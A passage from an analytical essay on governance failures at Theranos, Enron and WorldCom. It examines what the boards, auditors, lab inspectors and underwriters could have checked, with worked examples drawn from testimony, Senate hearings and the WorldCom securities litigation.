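Holmes's lawyer got Mattis to agree that he was in no position to evaluate the technology, because he had no background in science or engineering. Even without that background, the board could have requested a list of every kind of test the laboratory had run for patients in the past month, with the machine that ran each one.

The wording of a director's question would have mattered. Holmes testified under oath in the SEC's *In the Matter of Theranos, Inc* (2017) that one version of the device could probably already run "tens of tests" in 2010. She was talking about chemistry that her staff had developed and transferred to the machine. If a director had asked how many tests the device *could* run, she might have given a large number and defended it later. The number it was running for patients was never more than 12.

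The directors would also have needed to check the list with someone other than Holmes. Adam Rosendorff, who directed the laboratory from April 2013 to November 2014, told the jury that it used mostly other companies' machines. He had raised his worries about the Edison with Holmes and Balwani, and resigned because he felt under pressure to vouch for results he did not trust. In 2014 he was already preserving evidence and considering how to reveal the problems, though nobody can know what he would have told a director.

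A split-sample test would have checked Theranos's results directly. A nurse could have drawn two blood samples, within a few minutes of each other, from each of 50 volunteers. One set would have gone to Theranos under the names of ordinary patients and the other to an established laboratory, and someone independent of both would have compared the results. Theranos was familiar with the logistics. Holmes told the SEC that it had sometimes sent samples to outside laboratories when it tested staff at Safeway, the supermarket chain.

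Results differ slightly even between honest laboratories, so a single odd result would have proved little to a director checking Theranos's tests. The director would also have had to check in secret, because Holmes and Balwani made special arrangements for important visitors. In 2015, when they expected the *Journal*'s reporter to visit a testing centre in Arizona, they discussed changing something by the next day, and Holmes texted that they could do it "just for him only if he shows up". A director who gave his own name might have had the same treatment.

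Good results could also have been misleading, because most of them would have come from other companies' machines. Theranos said in 2014 that it offered about 200 tests. Suppose that 12 of those ran on the Edison and that a director picked ten tests at random. The chance that none of the ten involved the Edison was

(188/200) × (187/199) × … × (179/191) ≈ 0.53

So he would have missed the device more than half the time, and might have concluded that it worked. He would have needed the list of machines as well as the comparison.

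In 2013, Mattis pushed for a pilot project on large naval vessels that would have run Theranos's devices side by side with approved equipment (Ordonez, 2021, *Former Theranos board member, investor testifies against Elizabeth Holmes*). The project never took place, but he joined the board anyway.

Other checks would have needed only a telephone call to Pfizer or the FDA. A Pfizer representative testified that his company had no meaningful dealings with Theranos after 2008, and Pfizer had never validated the device. According to a summary of the SEC's complaint by the health-care research firm Advisory Board (2018), Holmes told investors that the analyser did not need FDA approval. The FDA had told her in 2013 and 2014 that it did.

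Even a customer with no suspicion of fraud might reasonably want to compare a new laboratory's results with an old one's, although these checks are easy to design in hindsight. A check also had to be more than a formality. Walgreens had asked Theranos to get an outside opinion from Johns Hopkins University, but Johns Hopkins relied on information from Theranos and never validated the machine.

### How much power the board had

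Holmes held a majority of the votes through her Class B shares, which carried extra votes. The SEC described them as "super-majority" shares. According to CBS News' *Former U.S. Secretary of Defense testifies in court to being duped*, she held half of the company's stock.

The arithmetic shows why extra votes matter. If a founder owns a fraction *s* of all the shares, each with *k* votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote each, the founder's share of the votes is

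*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

Suppose, for illustration, that the founder's shares carried ten votes each and ordinary shares carried one. With half of the stock, she would hold 5/5.5 of the votes, or about 91 per cent. She would keep a majority until her holding fell to one-eleventh of the shares, about 9 per cent. Holmes could therefore have raised a great deal of money by issuing ordinary stock without losing control.

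A board has the legal right to decide who runs the company. But if Theranos's directors had dismissed Holmes, she could have used her votes to elect a friendlier board and return to her job. The SEC removed her control in a 2018 settlement, in which she agreed to convert her Class B shares into ordinary ones and to return 18.9 million shares.

Holmes's voting control made it hard for the board to dismiss her, but it explains much less about why the directors did not ask questions. Her votes could not stop a director from finding grounds for dismissal by telephoning Pfizer, visiting the laboratory or reading its records. A director could also have resigned publicly, which would have hurt Holmes because she had recruited famous people partly for their reputations.

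### An abandoned dismissal and a forced resignation

An earlier board reportedly tried to remove Holmes. Wilson writes in *Theranos and the Tale of the Disappearing Board of Directors* that two senior employees went to the board's chairman in March 2008 with evidence that Holmes had misled the directors about the technology and the revenue forecasts. The board decided to replace her as chief executive, but she talked the directors out of it. Less than two weeks later she fired both employees, and no director looked into why.

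Wilson, a compliance officer at a university health system, had no inside knowledge of these events and took his facts from the journalists John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal* and Rebecca Jarvis of ABC. No court or regulator seems to have tested the story, so it is weaker evidence than the trial record. The story also concerns a group of directors that was at least partly different, since Mattis arrived five years later and Roughead was in the Navy until 2011.

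If the account is accurate, the directors in 2008 believed they had the power to replace Holmes and were briefly willing to use it. They had evidence from insiders who were prepared to name the problem, which most boards never get. Their mistake was to let Holmes, the person they suspected, settle the matter by talking to them. WorldCom's audit committee also let Sullivan defend himself, but KPMG's auditors were there to tell the directors he was wrong.

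Wilson also says that the only director who stood up to Holmes and asked tough questions resigned under a baseless threat of litigation. He does not name the director, but the description fits Avie Tevanian, a former Apple software executive who left the board in 2007. This account has the same limits as the story of the failed dismissal, and "only" is too strong given the events of 2008 and Kovacevich's email in 2015. But a director who had seen a colleague leave this way would have learned that asking tough questions could get a director forced off the board.

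### Where the employees' warnings stopped

Erika Cheung tested patients' samples on the Edison from October 2013 to April 2014. Laboratories routinely check their machines by running samples with known contents, and they should not report patients' results from a machine that fails these quality-control checks. Cheung testified that the Edison failed them at alarming rates.

Tyler Shultz, another employee and George Shultz's grandson, had concerns similar to Cheung's. Both employees raised them in early 2014, and Tyler Shultz appealed directly to Holmes. Rosendorff also complained to Holmes and Balwani, and even Holmes's brother passed concerns upward. Nguyen recorded that Holmes and Balwani dismissed the employees' worries or blamed the problems on something other than the device. Holmes conceded at her trial that a federal inspection report had later vindicated what Cheung and Tyler Shultz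 told her.

The employees' complaints therefore went to the two people with the most reason to suppress them. Wilson found no system for the board to monitor the laboratory's compliance, so the staff had no obvious way to reach the outside directors. At WorldCom, by contrast, Cynthia Cooper could take her findings to the chairman of the audit committee.

Tyler Shultz has said in interviews that he told his grandfather, the Theranos director George Shultz, about the problems, and that his grandfather trusted Holmes instead. If so, the warning reached a director, but he had heard Holmes's side first and had no independent expert to consult. The warning would also make it harder to understand why George Shultz, at 96, testified under oath that probing had not occurred to him.

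The warnings had more effect outside the company. Cheung wrote to federal regulators, saying that she was ashamed not to have complained sooner. By May 2015 Balwani had guessed that she, Tyler Shultz and Rosendorff were talking to Carreyrou. Holmes tried to silence them by threatening lawsuits, and admitted at the trial that she had been "aggressive". Inspectors arrived unannounced in August and September, and Carreyrou's article followed in October. Holmes had heard complaints in early 2014 that took about a year and a half to become public.

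### The case for the directors

Many people who examined Theranos more closely than its directors did were also deceived. In January 2014, Partner Fund Management sent Holmes and Balwani two pages of questions to remove any doubt about what the device could do, and they answered that it had no limitations. When the fund's managing partner went to a Walgreens store for a test, staff drew blood from his vein. Holmes and Balwani falsely assured him that Theranos's device had still done the analysis. So an investor could ask specific questions, see a discrepancy himself, and still end up with a false answer.

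The press also failed to detect the deception at first. Holmes told Roger Parloff of *Fortune* that Theranos did not buy analysers from other companies, and he printed the claim. In *How Theranos Misled Me*, Parloff (2015) acknowledged that his article had also made the "whopping false statement" that the company offered 200 tests without a syringe.

Theranos seems to have concealed information from its board in particular. Slashdot's *Theranos Used Shell Company To Secretly Buy Outside Lab Equipment, Says Report* relayed the *Journal*'s finding, based on the depositions, that the company had allegedly misled its directors about its laboratory tests. It had also bought commercial equipment through a shell company, so even a director who checked the purchase records might have missed the purchases. Wilson, who is generally harsh on the board, accepts that none of its members took part in the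 fraud, and he does not think it is clear that more active directors would have changed the outcome.

The directors' lack of expertise is a weaker excuse than it seems. Reingold (2015) noted in *Theranos' board* that six of the 12 directors in October 2015 were retired officials with no medical or technology experience, and that their average age was 80. But by then the board also included the surgeon Bill Frist and William Foege, an epidemiologist who had directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and either could have told the others how to compare two laboratories' results.

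Some outsiders doubted the company's claims. Pfizer found a report from Theranos unbelievable, Schering-Plough's representative thought Holmes "cagey", and a third drug company, Celgene, decided to stay with established methods. These companies had scientists who could assess the data, and they had little to lose by turning Theranos down. The directors could have hired such scientists but relied on Holmes instead, while she used their reputations to attract money. At her trial, Holmes cited the board's expertise in her own defence, according to an NPR account reported by Dark Daily, a laboratory news site.

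The directors' position is strongest for the period before the *Journal*'s article, when they had little reason to suspect a deception that had fooled so many others. The article made a specific allegation public on 15 October 2015, and any director could then have asked the laboratory's staff whether it was true. Many had little time to do so as directors, because Theranos cut the board from 12 members to five within two weeks, as Fortune (2015) reported. The smaller board had much longer, but according to Axios, Theranos had still not commissioned an outside investigation as of 20 March 2017.

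## What the outside auditors and inspectors saw

Directors who cannot check a company's figures themselves rely on outside auditors and inspectors to do it. These outsiders failed at all three companies. At Enron, Arthur Andersen's partners saw the danger and approved the accounts anyway. At WorldCom, managers kept Andersen away from the evidence, and Andersen did not tell the directors about this. Theranos went years without an audit, and its managers reportedly kept an inspector away from the Edison, its blood-testing device.

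### Why reputation should keep an auditor honest

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the law professor Reinier Kraakman set out the theory of gatekeepers, outside professionals such as auditors who can block wrongdoing by withholding approval that a company needs. A public company needs an audit opinion, so an auditor who refuses to sign can disrupt a fraud without proving it in court. Kraakman mainly wanted to know when the law should punish gatekeepers who let wrongdoing through. He argued that punishment works only if gatekeepers can detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost and the wrongdoer cannot find a more obliging gatekeeper or do without one.

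John Coffee, another law professor, applied the theory to Enron in *Understanding Enron* (2002). Investors value an auditor's signature because they trust the firm, which has built up that trust over many years and many clients. No single client's fee should be worth risking it. In symbols, the firm should refuse to sign if

*p* × *L* > *F*

where *p* is the chance that the fraud comes out and people blame the auditor, *L* is what the firm would then lose from its other clients, and *F* is what this client pays. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, when Andersen was taking in roughly $9 billion a year worldwide. Suppose that Andersen stood to lose only one year's revenue. It should then have given up a year of Enron's fees rather than accept a risk greater than 52/9,000, or about 0.6 per cent. (This uses revenue in place of profit, which makes little difference if Enron was about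 as profitable as Andersen's other clients.)

### The briefing of February 1999

Enron's audit committee met in London for about 90 minutes on 7 February 1999, at the start of a trip to inspect the company's foreign operations. Four Andersen representatives attended, including David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, and Thomas Bauer, a senior member of his team. They gave the directors a one-page sheet listing four accounting issues. One was "highly structured transactions", the deals that Enron built out of several special purpose entities. Under the heading "Risk Profile", Andersen had graded each issue high, medium or low for accounting judgements, disclosure judgements and rule changes, and every issue was graded high in at least one of these categories.

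Duncan's own copy, which the directors did not receive, was more detailed. On it he had written that Andersen was "on board with all of these" but that many "push limits" and that others might take a different view. When the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked Bauer about this note, his lawyer replied in May 2002 that it reflected what Duncan and others had discussed with the board committee, and that they had described some areas as "pushing the limits" or "at the edge".

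Jaedicke, the audit committee's chairman, remembered the meeting differently. He told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations under oath that he had taken "H" to mark important areas that needed careful judgement. He pointed to the line on purchase accounting, the rules for recording an acquisition, which Andersen had graded high for judgement but low for rule changes because the rules were well established. He therefore saw the sheet as a guide to where the committee should focus. He did not remember the words "push limits". Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the hearing, replied that if "H" meant a high risk of rule changes in one column, it meant a high risk in the accounting judgement in the next.

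Levin had the better argument about the sheet, since "Risk Profile" is a strange name for a list of important topics. It is less clear what Duncan said aloud. Bauer's lawyer wrote more than three years after the meeting, when prosecutors had indicted Andersen and the firm had a strong reason to show that it had warned the board. Jaedicke had an equally strong reason to deny it. The minutes record only that Duncan reviewed "selected observations", including a risk profile. Duncan's note is the best evidence because he wrote it before anyone was looking for someone to blame, though it does not prove that he used those words at the meeting.

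Even on Bauer's account, Andersen gave an endorsement along with its warning. It recommended no change, and no director asked for a second opinion. Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001. Its lawyers later said the firm had wanted the directors to know that others might find Enron's accounting improper, and that if one element of a structured deal failed, the whole deal might fail. A director could have acted on that warning if it had been stated so plainly, but it was much harder to extract from a grid of letters. Jaedicke testified that the auditors usually expressed "comfort" when he asked them about the deals in private, which would have made the warning even harder to recognize.

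The directors also relied on managers to tell them what Andersen thought. In October 1999 Norman Blake, a member of the Finance Committee, asked whether Andersen had reviewed LJM2, a private fund run by Fastow that did business with Enron. Enron's chief accounting officer answered that Andersen was "fine with it". In May 2000 he gave a similar assurance about the first of the Raptors, entities that Enron used to keep investment losses out of its reported income. Blake testified that the board would never have approved LJM2 if it had heard that Andersen had reservations. None of the audit committee members whom Senate staff interviewed had ever called Andersen to ask.

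### What Andersen's partners told one another

Andersen's partners were blunter in private. The firm assessed each client's risk every year, and it put Enron in its "maximum" category in both 1999 and 2000. Duncan and four other partners signed the second assessment, which noted that Enron had aggressive earnings targets and used numerous complex transactions to reach them. Another comment mentioned "form over substance transactions", meaning deals whose legal form differs from what they actually do. Jaedicke said he did not recall ever hearing that phrase, and that the committee's discussion would have been very different if Duncan had shown it this assessment.

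On 5 February 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email that one of them wrote the next day, they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest as both Enron's finance chief and the manager of funds that did business with it, how much he was earning from those funds, the amounts Enron was keeping off its balance sheet, and its mark-to-market earnings, which are profits recorded by revaluing contracts at current prices. The partner who wrote the email called these earnings "intelligent gambling". The partners concluded that Andersen had the right people and procedures to manage the risk, and kept the client.

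A week later Andersen's team briefed the audit committee again. Enron's corporate secretary wrote down that in a number of areas the accounting rules had "not kept up" with the company's practices, so some interpretation was necessary. Andersen also told the committee at its February meetings that the firm was independent of Enron. The directors told Senate staff that they had known of no tension between the two firms. If that is true, they did not know that Andersen had just considered dropping Enron as a client.

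Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen had also charged $5.7 million, on top of its regular audit fees, for advice on Fastow's funds and a similar partnership called Chewco, so its auditors had to judge deals that the firm had been paid to advise on. Jaedicke thought that early involvement helped the auditors understand the transactions. He also said that Andersen's review of Enron's controls went further than an ordinary audit, and that Andersen, not management, decided what to examine. But when Senator Susan Collins asked whether he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to management, he said no: "They would not last very long if they did that."

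Carl Bass's experience bears him out. Bass was a senior partner in the group that advised Andersen's audit teams on difficult accounting questions, and he had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Joseph Berardino, the head of Andersen, visited Enron in February 2001. The next month, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Bass from his role overseeing the Enron audit. The directors whom Senate staff interviewed had not heard about the visit or the removal, although Jaedicke had regularly offered Andersen time alone with the committee. Directors would have found it easier to understand that management had had a critical auditor removed than to follow any explanation of the Raptors.

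In the autumn of 2001 Andersen decided that an accounting method it had advocated for the Raptors broke the rules. Enron had to reduce its shareholders' equity, the value of its assets minus its debts, by $1.2 billion. Lord Wakeham, the director who was also an accountant, had assumed that Andersen would stand by its advice and was shocked when it did not.

### Andersen's conviction and the Supreme Court

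As the SEC began asking questions about Enron in October 2001, Andersen employees shredded large quantities of documents and deleted emails. They stopped in November, after the SEC subpoenaed the firm. Prosecutors charged Andersen with persuading its employees to destroy documents to keep them from investigators, and a jury convicted the firm in June 2002.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed Andersen's conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). The law made it a crime to "corruptly" persuade someone to withhold or destroy documents needed for an official proceeding. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed it was acting lawfully. She had also not required them to link the shredding to a particular proceeding that Andersen foresaw. The Court observed that companies routinely tell employees to discard old files, which is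 not wrong in itself, and held that the jury should have had to find that Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

Prosecutors chose not to retry the case. Neither the verdict nor the reversal settled whether the audits were any good, because the charge concerned only what Andersen did with its files afterwards. The evidence about the audits comes from the surviving papers.

### An auditor without the ledger

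Andersen called WorldCom a "Crown jewel" among its clients. Its risk-scoring tool rated WorldCom a "high" risk, but the audit team overrode the result and raised the rating to "maximum". One senior partner wrote in 1999, "If this job is not maximum, none are." Beresford and colleagues found no evidence that the rating led Andersen to test more entries, or that Andersen told the audit committee about it.

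In a traditional audit, staff check many individual transactions and balances against documents. Andersen instead identified the main risks, asked whether WorldCom had controls for them, and tested relatively few entries if the controls seemed sound. Other audit firms worked in a similar way, and Andersen told the audit committee about its approach. This approach is vulnerable to senior executives, who are responsible for the controls and can override them. The SEC's chief accountant had warned auditors about this in October 1999. WorldCom's accountants would record entries worth hundreds of millions of dollars because Sullivan or Myers told them to, and Andersen seems not to have noticed how often these entries had no supporting documents.

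Andersen's tests of capital spending could miss the fraud because they started from individual projects. Its staff chose a handful of construction projects and checked an invoice or similar document for each. But the line costs that Sullivan had turned into assets did not belong to any project, so no sample of projects could have included them. To find them, Andersen needed to start from the total in the asset accounts and trace it back to projects. Andersen's own papers valued the projects that WorldCom had closed in the first nine months of 2001 at $2.7 billion, while a schedule from WorldCom gave $5.6 billion. The special committee thought the difference might well include the false assets, but could not be certain. It found no sign that anyone at Andersen had noticed the difference.

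Access to the computerised ledger would have made the search much easier. WorldCom's treasurer ordered in 1998 that Andersen never be given it, and Myers wrote the following April that "we fought" Andersen over this for two years. Ebbers, Sullivan, Myers and Stephanie Scott, the vice president of financial reporting, assured Andersen in quarterly letters that it had received all the company's financial records, which Andersen's staff knew was untrue. Auditing standards describe denied access as a possible sign of fraud, but Andersen apparently never mentioned the refusal to the audit committee. It asked management for a list of significant entries made after the end of each quarter, in effect relying on Sullivan and Myers to point out their own false entries.

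Andersen did receive one direct warning. In October 2000, WorldCom employees in Britain told Andersen's British team that American managers had made them release $33.6 million of line cost accruals without support. The British auditors reported this to their American colleagues, who accepted management's explanation. Andersen's notes include the phrase "Forgot to tell us during the year". Myers reprimanded the employee who had spoken up, and wrote to British staff in 2002 that "NO communication with auditors is allowed" unless they had first spoken to Scott and him.

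The committee saw only some of Andersen's documents, so Andersen may have had explanations that are missing from this account. Andersen's silence about the ledger seems harder to explain.

### How to satisfy a test for unusual changes

Andersen searched WorldCom's accounts for figures that had changed unexpectedly since an earlier quarter. If it found none, it generally did no further work. It used software for some of these comparisons and made mistakes, such as comparing one part of the company in one quarter with the whole company in another. Even without these mistakes, the test would have been weak, because Sullivan could choose false entries that would pass it.

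Let *C* be the true line costs in a quarter and *R* the revenue. To report line costs of 42 per cent of revenue, the same as before, an executive needs a false entry of

*E* = *C* − 0.42*R*

In the second quarter of 2001, *C* was $4.34 billion and *R* was about $8.9 billion, so *E* comes to roughly $600 million. Vinson's two entries that quarter totaled $610 million. When business got worse, Sullivan needed a larger entry, but the reported ratio looked just as steady, so WorldCom attracted less attention than an honest company would have in a bad quarter.

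Andersen could have treated the steadiness itself as suspicious. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest company in such a turbulent industry had a one-in-three chance each quarter of keeping the ratio within a narrow band, independently of other quarters. Its chance of eight steady quarters in a row would be (1/3)⁸, or 1 in 6,561. This test would have caught WorldCom, but an executive who knew about it could have added random variation to the figures. Anyone who controls the totals can satisfy a test that uses only the totals. An auditor therefore needs evidence the executive doesn't control, such as a bill from another carrier or a visit to a building site.

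WorldCom's staff also altered the reports they gave Andersen. Each quarter the auditors received a revenue report with a schedule called "Corporate Unallocated", listing revenue that headquarters had recorded outside the sales regions. Many of these items were improper, and in the third quarter of 2001 the total jumped by 42 per cent. According to three colleagues, Scott had them prepare a different version, which some employees called the "Special MonRev". They moved the large, round sums into the sales regions so that Andersen could no longer see them as separate items, and spread them over three months to remove a spike in September. Where a region's revenue was falling, they added a few million dollars to level it out.

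| Period in 2001 | "Corporate Unallocated" revenue in the original report ($ million) | In the version for Andersen ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter | 299 | 88 |
| Fourth quarter | 157 | 105 |
| Full year | 761 | 497 |

Scott told the special committee that she had only corrected misclassified items and that the new versions were for everyone. But senior executives continued to receive the originals, and WorldCom did not change its ledger to match the new versions. Notes and emails from the time also support her colleagues' account.

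Andersen told management in advance what it intended to test. In August 2001 Scott passed Andersen's plan for testing capital spending to Myers and Abide. Normand, who had also reviewed the plan, wrote to Myers, "You know what my only concern is." A few days later Abide's staff moved $544 million of capitalised line costs out of the construction accounts Andersen was going to examine, and in September they moved another $560 million. Andersen ran its tests in October and November. The committee could not ask any of the three men about this, so their motive has to be inferred, but they very likely meant to hide the costs from Andersen.

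Someone at Andersen may have seen the need for an unannounced check. A handwritten note from a December 2001 meeting mentions manual journal entries, the word "surprise" and the question "How deep are we going?" The committee found no record of further tests.

### Theranos's missing audits

Danise Yam, Theranos's controller, was the first prosecution witness at Holmes's trial. She testified that the company had gone years without an audit of its financial statements, according to Prison Professors, a website for people facing federal prison.

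An audit would have tested the revenue figures given to investors. Courthouse News reported Yam's testimony that Theranos had lost about $585 million by 2015 and had only about $429,000 in revenue during a period when it raised nearly $1 billion. The outlet put 2014 revenue at about $14,000, but prosecutors later put it at $150,000. Investors had been told to expect $140 million. Holmes's lawyer correctly pointed out that revenue is different from cash, since a company may receive money before it can count it as revenue. But Yam also said that Theranos was increasingly short of cash in 2013 and 2014, according to CBS News' *Theranos Trial*.

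Holmes also had two revenue forecasts for 2015. According to the trade publication CFO, she gave Yam an estimate of $100 million for use by a firm that was helping to price employees' stock options. Investors received a document that forecast $990 million. Yam had not prepared it and said she never gave investors projections. A lower forecast would tend to reduce the estimated value of the shares, and so the price of employees' options. The options firm and the investors each had only one of the forecasts. An auditor with access to Yam's files and the investors' papers could have compared them and asked Holmes which one she believed.

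A financial audit would not have shown whether Theranos's blood tests worked. An auditor might have approved accurate accounts for a company with huge losses and a machine that did not work.

### What the laboratory inspectors saw

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, a federal agency, regulates American medical laboratories, often with the help of state inspectors. They check things such as staff qualifications, laboratory procedures and quality-control records, but not what a company tells its investors.

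A state inspector visited Theranos in late 2013, soon after it began testing patients' blood. Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* (2018) reports that Theranos kept its commercial analysers and its Edisons in separate parts of the laboratory. The inspector saw only the commercial machines, because Balwani had told employees not to enter or leave the other part. The visit led to only minor criticisms, and the inspector's findings may have been accurate for the machines on view. Carreyrou relied heavily on former employees, some of whom had fallen out with the company, but hiding the Edisons would fit with the faked demonstrations that Theranos gave other visitors.

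The federal inspectors who came in September 2015 knew where to look because Erika Cheung had written to their agency. Theranos had already stopped using the Edison, so they could not watch it test patients' blood, but they could read its quality-control records, which supported the complaints that Cheung and Tyler Shultz had made in 2014. In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that deficiencies at the laboratory put patients in "immediate jeopardy". It revoked the laboratory's certificate that July and barred Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years.

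### Why reputation was not enough

One of Coffee's explanations for why gatekeepers had become less careful by the time Enron collapsed was that they had less to fear from the courts. In 1994 the Supreme Court ended investors' right to sue those who merely aided a securities fraud, and in 1995 Congress made securities-fraud lawsuits harder to bring and often limited an auditor's share of the damages. Andersen's files can't really test an explanation about a change across the whole profession, but they suggest that the firm still worried about being sued. The partner who insisted on a "maximum" risk rating for WorldCom said that the company's stock-market value alone justified it. Although a high market value doesn't prove that executives are lying, it means that investors will lose more, and perhaps sue for more, if they are.

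Coffee also blamed consulting. A public company that dismisses its auditor has to disclose it, and investors may wonder why. But it can cut the auditor's consulting work without telling anyone, so managers can quietly punish a strict audit. The fees fit this explanation well. Consulting made up more than half of the fees Enron paid Andersen in 2000. At WorldCom, about $50 million of the $64 million in fees from 1999 to 2001 was for consulting, tax and litigation work. Andersen told WorldCom's audit committee that it was billing less for the audit than it cost, and called the difference a "continuing investment" in the company. Still, nobody has produced a document in which a partner trades an opinion for consulting work. Enron's management also had a more direct method, which was to ask for Bass's removal.

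His third explanation was the stock-market bubble. While prices were rising, investors paid little attention to audit quality, so an audit firm gained little by being strict. Andersen's audit proposal for 2000 suggests a slightly different incentive. In it, Andersen told WorldCom's audit committee that no client was more important to its reputation in telecommunications. Until a fraud comes out, an auditor may gain more prestige from keeping a famous client than from dropping one, in which case concern for its reputation encourages it to sign off on the accounts.

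The people making the decision may also have had different interests from the firm. Suppose that a partner would lose 90 per cent of his income if Andersen dropped his main client, and all of it if the firm collapsed. He would do better keeping the client unless the chance of collapse was above 90 per cent, even though the firm should have dropped the client at 0.6 per cent. This could explain Duncan's behaviour, and perhaps that of Andersen's office in Jackson, Mississippi, whose largest client was WorldCom. It doesn't explain why 14 senior partners, most of whom presumably had other clients, also chose to keep Enron. The simplest reading of their email is that they wrongly thought they could manage the risk.

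All of these explanations fit Enron better than WorldCom, because the auditors at Enron knew what they were approving. Andersen's team at WorldCom did not know about the false assets, but it failed by accepting that it didn't know. Its temptation was smaller and more ordinary. Demanding the ledger would have meant a quarrel with Sullivan and more work on an audit that already lost money, to guard against a fraud the team thought unlikely.

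Theranos fails one of Kraakman's conditions because it could raise money without the gatekeeper, in this case an auditor. Its investors could have insisted on audited accounts, but they handed over hundreds of millions of dollars without them.

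## Court rulings on what should have been noticed

WorldCom sold about $5 billion of bonds in May 2000 and $11.9 billion in May 2001, then the largest public sale of debt in American history. The underwriters, the banks that handled the sales, had a clean opinion on the annual accounts from WorldCom's auditor, Andersen. When investors sued them after the collapse, the banks argued that they had been entitled to trust the auditor. Denise Cote, the federal judge in charge of the lawsuits, refused to accept this defense without a trial in *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2004).

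### When an overseer may rely on an expert

The investors sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. A company that sells securities to the public must file a registration statement describing itself and its finances. If the statement contains a material falsehood, investors can sue the directors, the auditor and the underwriters without proving that any of them knew about it. To escape liability, an underwriter or director must prove a defence that depends on who vouched for the false figure.

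If an expert certified the figure, as an auditor does with annual accounts, the defendant does not have to show that he investigated it, only that he believed it and had no reasonable ground for doubt. For anything else, including unaudited quarterly results, he has to show that he investigated reasonably and then had good grounds for his belief. The standard in both cases is what a "prudent man" would do in managing his own property.

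A red flag removes the first, easier defence. Cote defined a red flag as "any information that strips a defendant of his confidence" in the accuracy of the audited figures, as quoted by the law firm Proskauer. A defendant who had such information needed to ask further questions, even if the auditor had signed off on the figures.

### WorldCom's ratio and its competitors'

WorldCom reported that line costs took 43 per cent of its revenue in 1999. The investors' expert calculated the equivalent figure as 46.8 per cent at AT&T and 53.2 per cent at Sprint, WorldCom's two closest competitors. All three companies were competing hard on price.

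The banks replied that the expert's figures for AT&T and Sprint included what those companies spent on running their own lines, while WorldCom's figure covered only payments to other companies. If they were right, the true gap was smaller and may not have existed. Cote left that dispute to a jury.

Cote rejected the banks' broader arguments. The banks said that anyone could have seen the gap and nobody had called it a sign of fraud, but she held that they still had to apply their own expertise to public information. They also said that an audited figure could never be a red flag. She answered that the investors were using facts from outside WorldCom's accounts to question a figure inside them, and that an auditor's approval did not make those facts irrelevant. She also held that the banks could have to inquire without "clear and direct" notice of an accounting problem.

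Cote therefore held only that a jury could find a red flag. No jury decided whether there was one, because the remaining banks settled in 2005.

The ratio may have been more useful as a legal argument than as a clue to the fraud. According to the banks, the investors' expert thought that WorldCom had understated its 1999 line costs by only $60 million. (Cote did not consider this because the banks raised it too late.) WorldCom's revenue was more than $30 billion, so that would have changed the ratio by less than 0.2 of a percentage point. The expert's figure may be too low, given how many accruals WorldCom improperly released in 1999 and 2000, but even an understatement ten times as large would explain only about half of the gap with AT&T. A bank that investigated the 1999 ratio might have found an innocent reason for most of the difference and stopped investigating.

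By the spring of 2001 there was more evidence to find. An internal budget dated 20 March projected line costs of $4.65 billion for the first quarter, but on 26 April WorldCom reported $4.1 billion. The budget also forecast a ratio of 47.6 per cent for the year. The banks objected that nobody had authenticated the document, and argued that WorldCom would never have given them anything that revealed the fraud. WorldCom probably would have refused to show them the budget, but the refusal itself would have been useful information for banks selling $11.9 billion of bonds.

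### What the banks asked

The banks investigated WorldCom before the 2001 sale largely by reading its filings and board minutes and making a few telephone calls. On 30 April they asked Sullivan whether he had anything else material to disclose, and he said no. His staff had moved $771 million of line costs out of expenses about a week earlier. On 9 May Andersen told the banks it had no accounting concerns.

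In February 2001 Bank of America, J.P. Morgan and Deutsche Bank all lowered their internal ratings of WorldCom's credit. J.P. Morgan then bought credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower fails to repay, and took care that WorldCom did not find out. Yet the script for the investor presentations described WorldCom's credit as the strongest among the largest broadband providers. The banks lowered their ratings because of debt and falling prices, so the downgrades are not evidence that they suspected fraud, but the banks could have pursued their doubts with Sullivan and Andersen.

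The banks also argued that no reasonable inquiry could have exposed a fraud that WorldCom's managers had hidden even from Andersen. Cote held that an underwriter's defence depends on whether it investigated reasonably, even if no investigation would have exposed the fraud. She did not expect the banks to repeat the audit, but noted that they had many options beyond collecting a letter from the auditor. Requiring overseers to investigate even when they might find nothing seems sensible, because they often cannot tell in advance which questions will reveal anything.

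### Cote and the special committee

WorldCom's special committee and Cote judged different people by different standards, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The committee was stating what it believed had happened. It concluded that the directors, who saw line costs only briefly, had missed no plain warning, though it said that some comparisons with competitors deserved questions. Cote was deciding only whether the investors had enough evidence for a trial against the banks, which claimed a sophisticated understanding of the telecommunications industry.

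Cote and the committee disagreed more about Ebbers's debts, which had troubled the committee most. Cote ruled that Ebbers's dependence on the share price was not a red flag for the banks, even though they knew its details, because they had no reason to think he would commit fraud.

Cote's view makes sense if the question is whether a particular figure is false, since many honest executives have most of their wealth in their company's shares. But a strong motive is still a good reason to check someone's work more carefully. The directors, unlike the banks, could also have reduced Ebbers's motive by refusing to lend him money and letting him sell his shares.

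Section 11 applies to directors too. Bert Roberts, WorldCom's chairman, asked Cote to dismiss the claim against him, arguing that he had reasonably relied on experts. Quimbee's *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a case summary, reports that the investors accepted that he had not known the accounts were false, but argued that he had ignored red flags and that relying on experts was not enough for the unaudited results. Cote denied his motion in March 2005.

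### What the directors paid

Outside directors rarely pay their own money when shareholders sue, because the company or its insurer pays. *Outside Directors' Liability* found only one earlier shareholder suit in which outside directors had personally contributed to a settlement.

Ten of WorldCom's outside directors first agreed to pay $18 million personally, as part of a $54 million settlement. *The WorldCom and Enron Settlements Imposing Personal Liability on Public Company Directors* (Ericson, Kee and colleagues) puts the $18 million at about 20 per cent of the directors' combined net worth, excluding their main homes and some other assets. That agreement fell through. Twelve directors eventually paid $24.75 million, according to the law review article *Outside Director Liability*.

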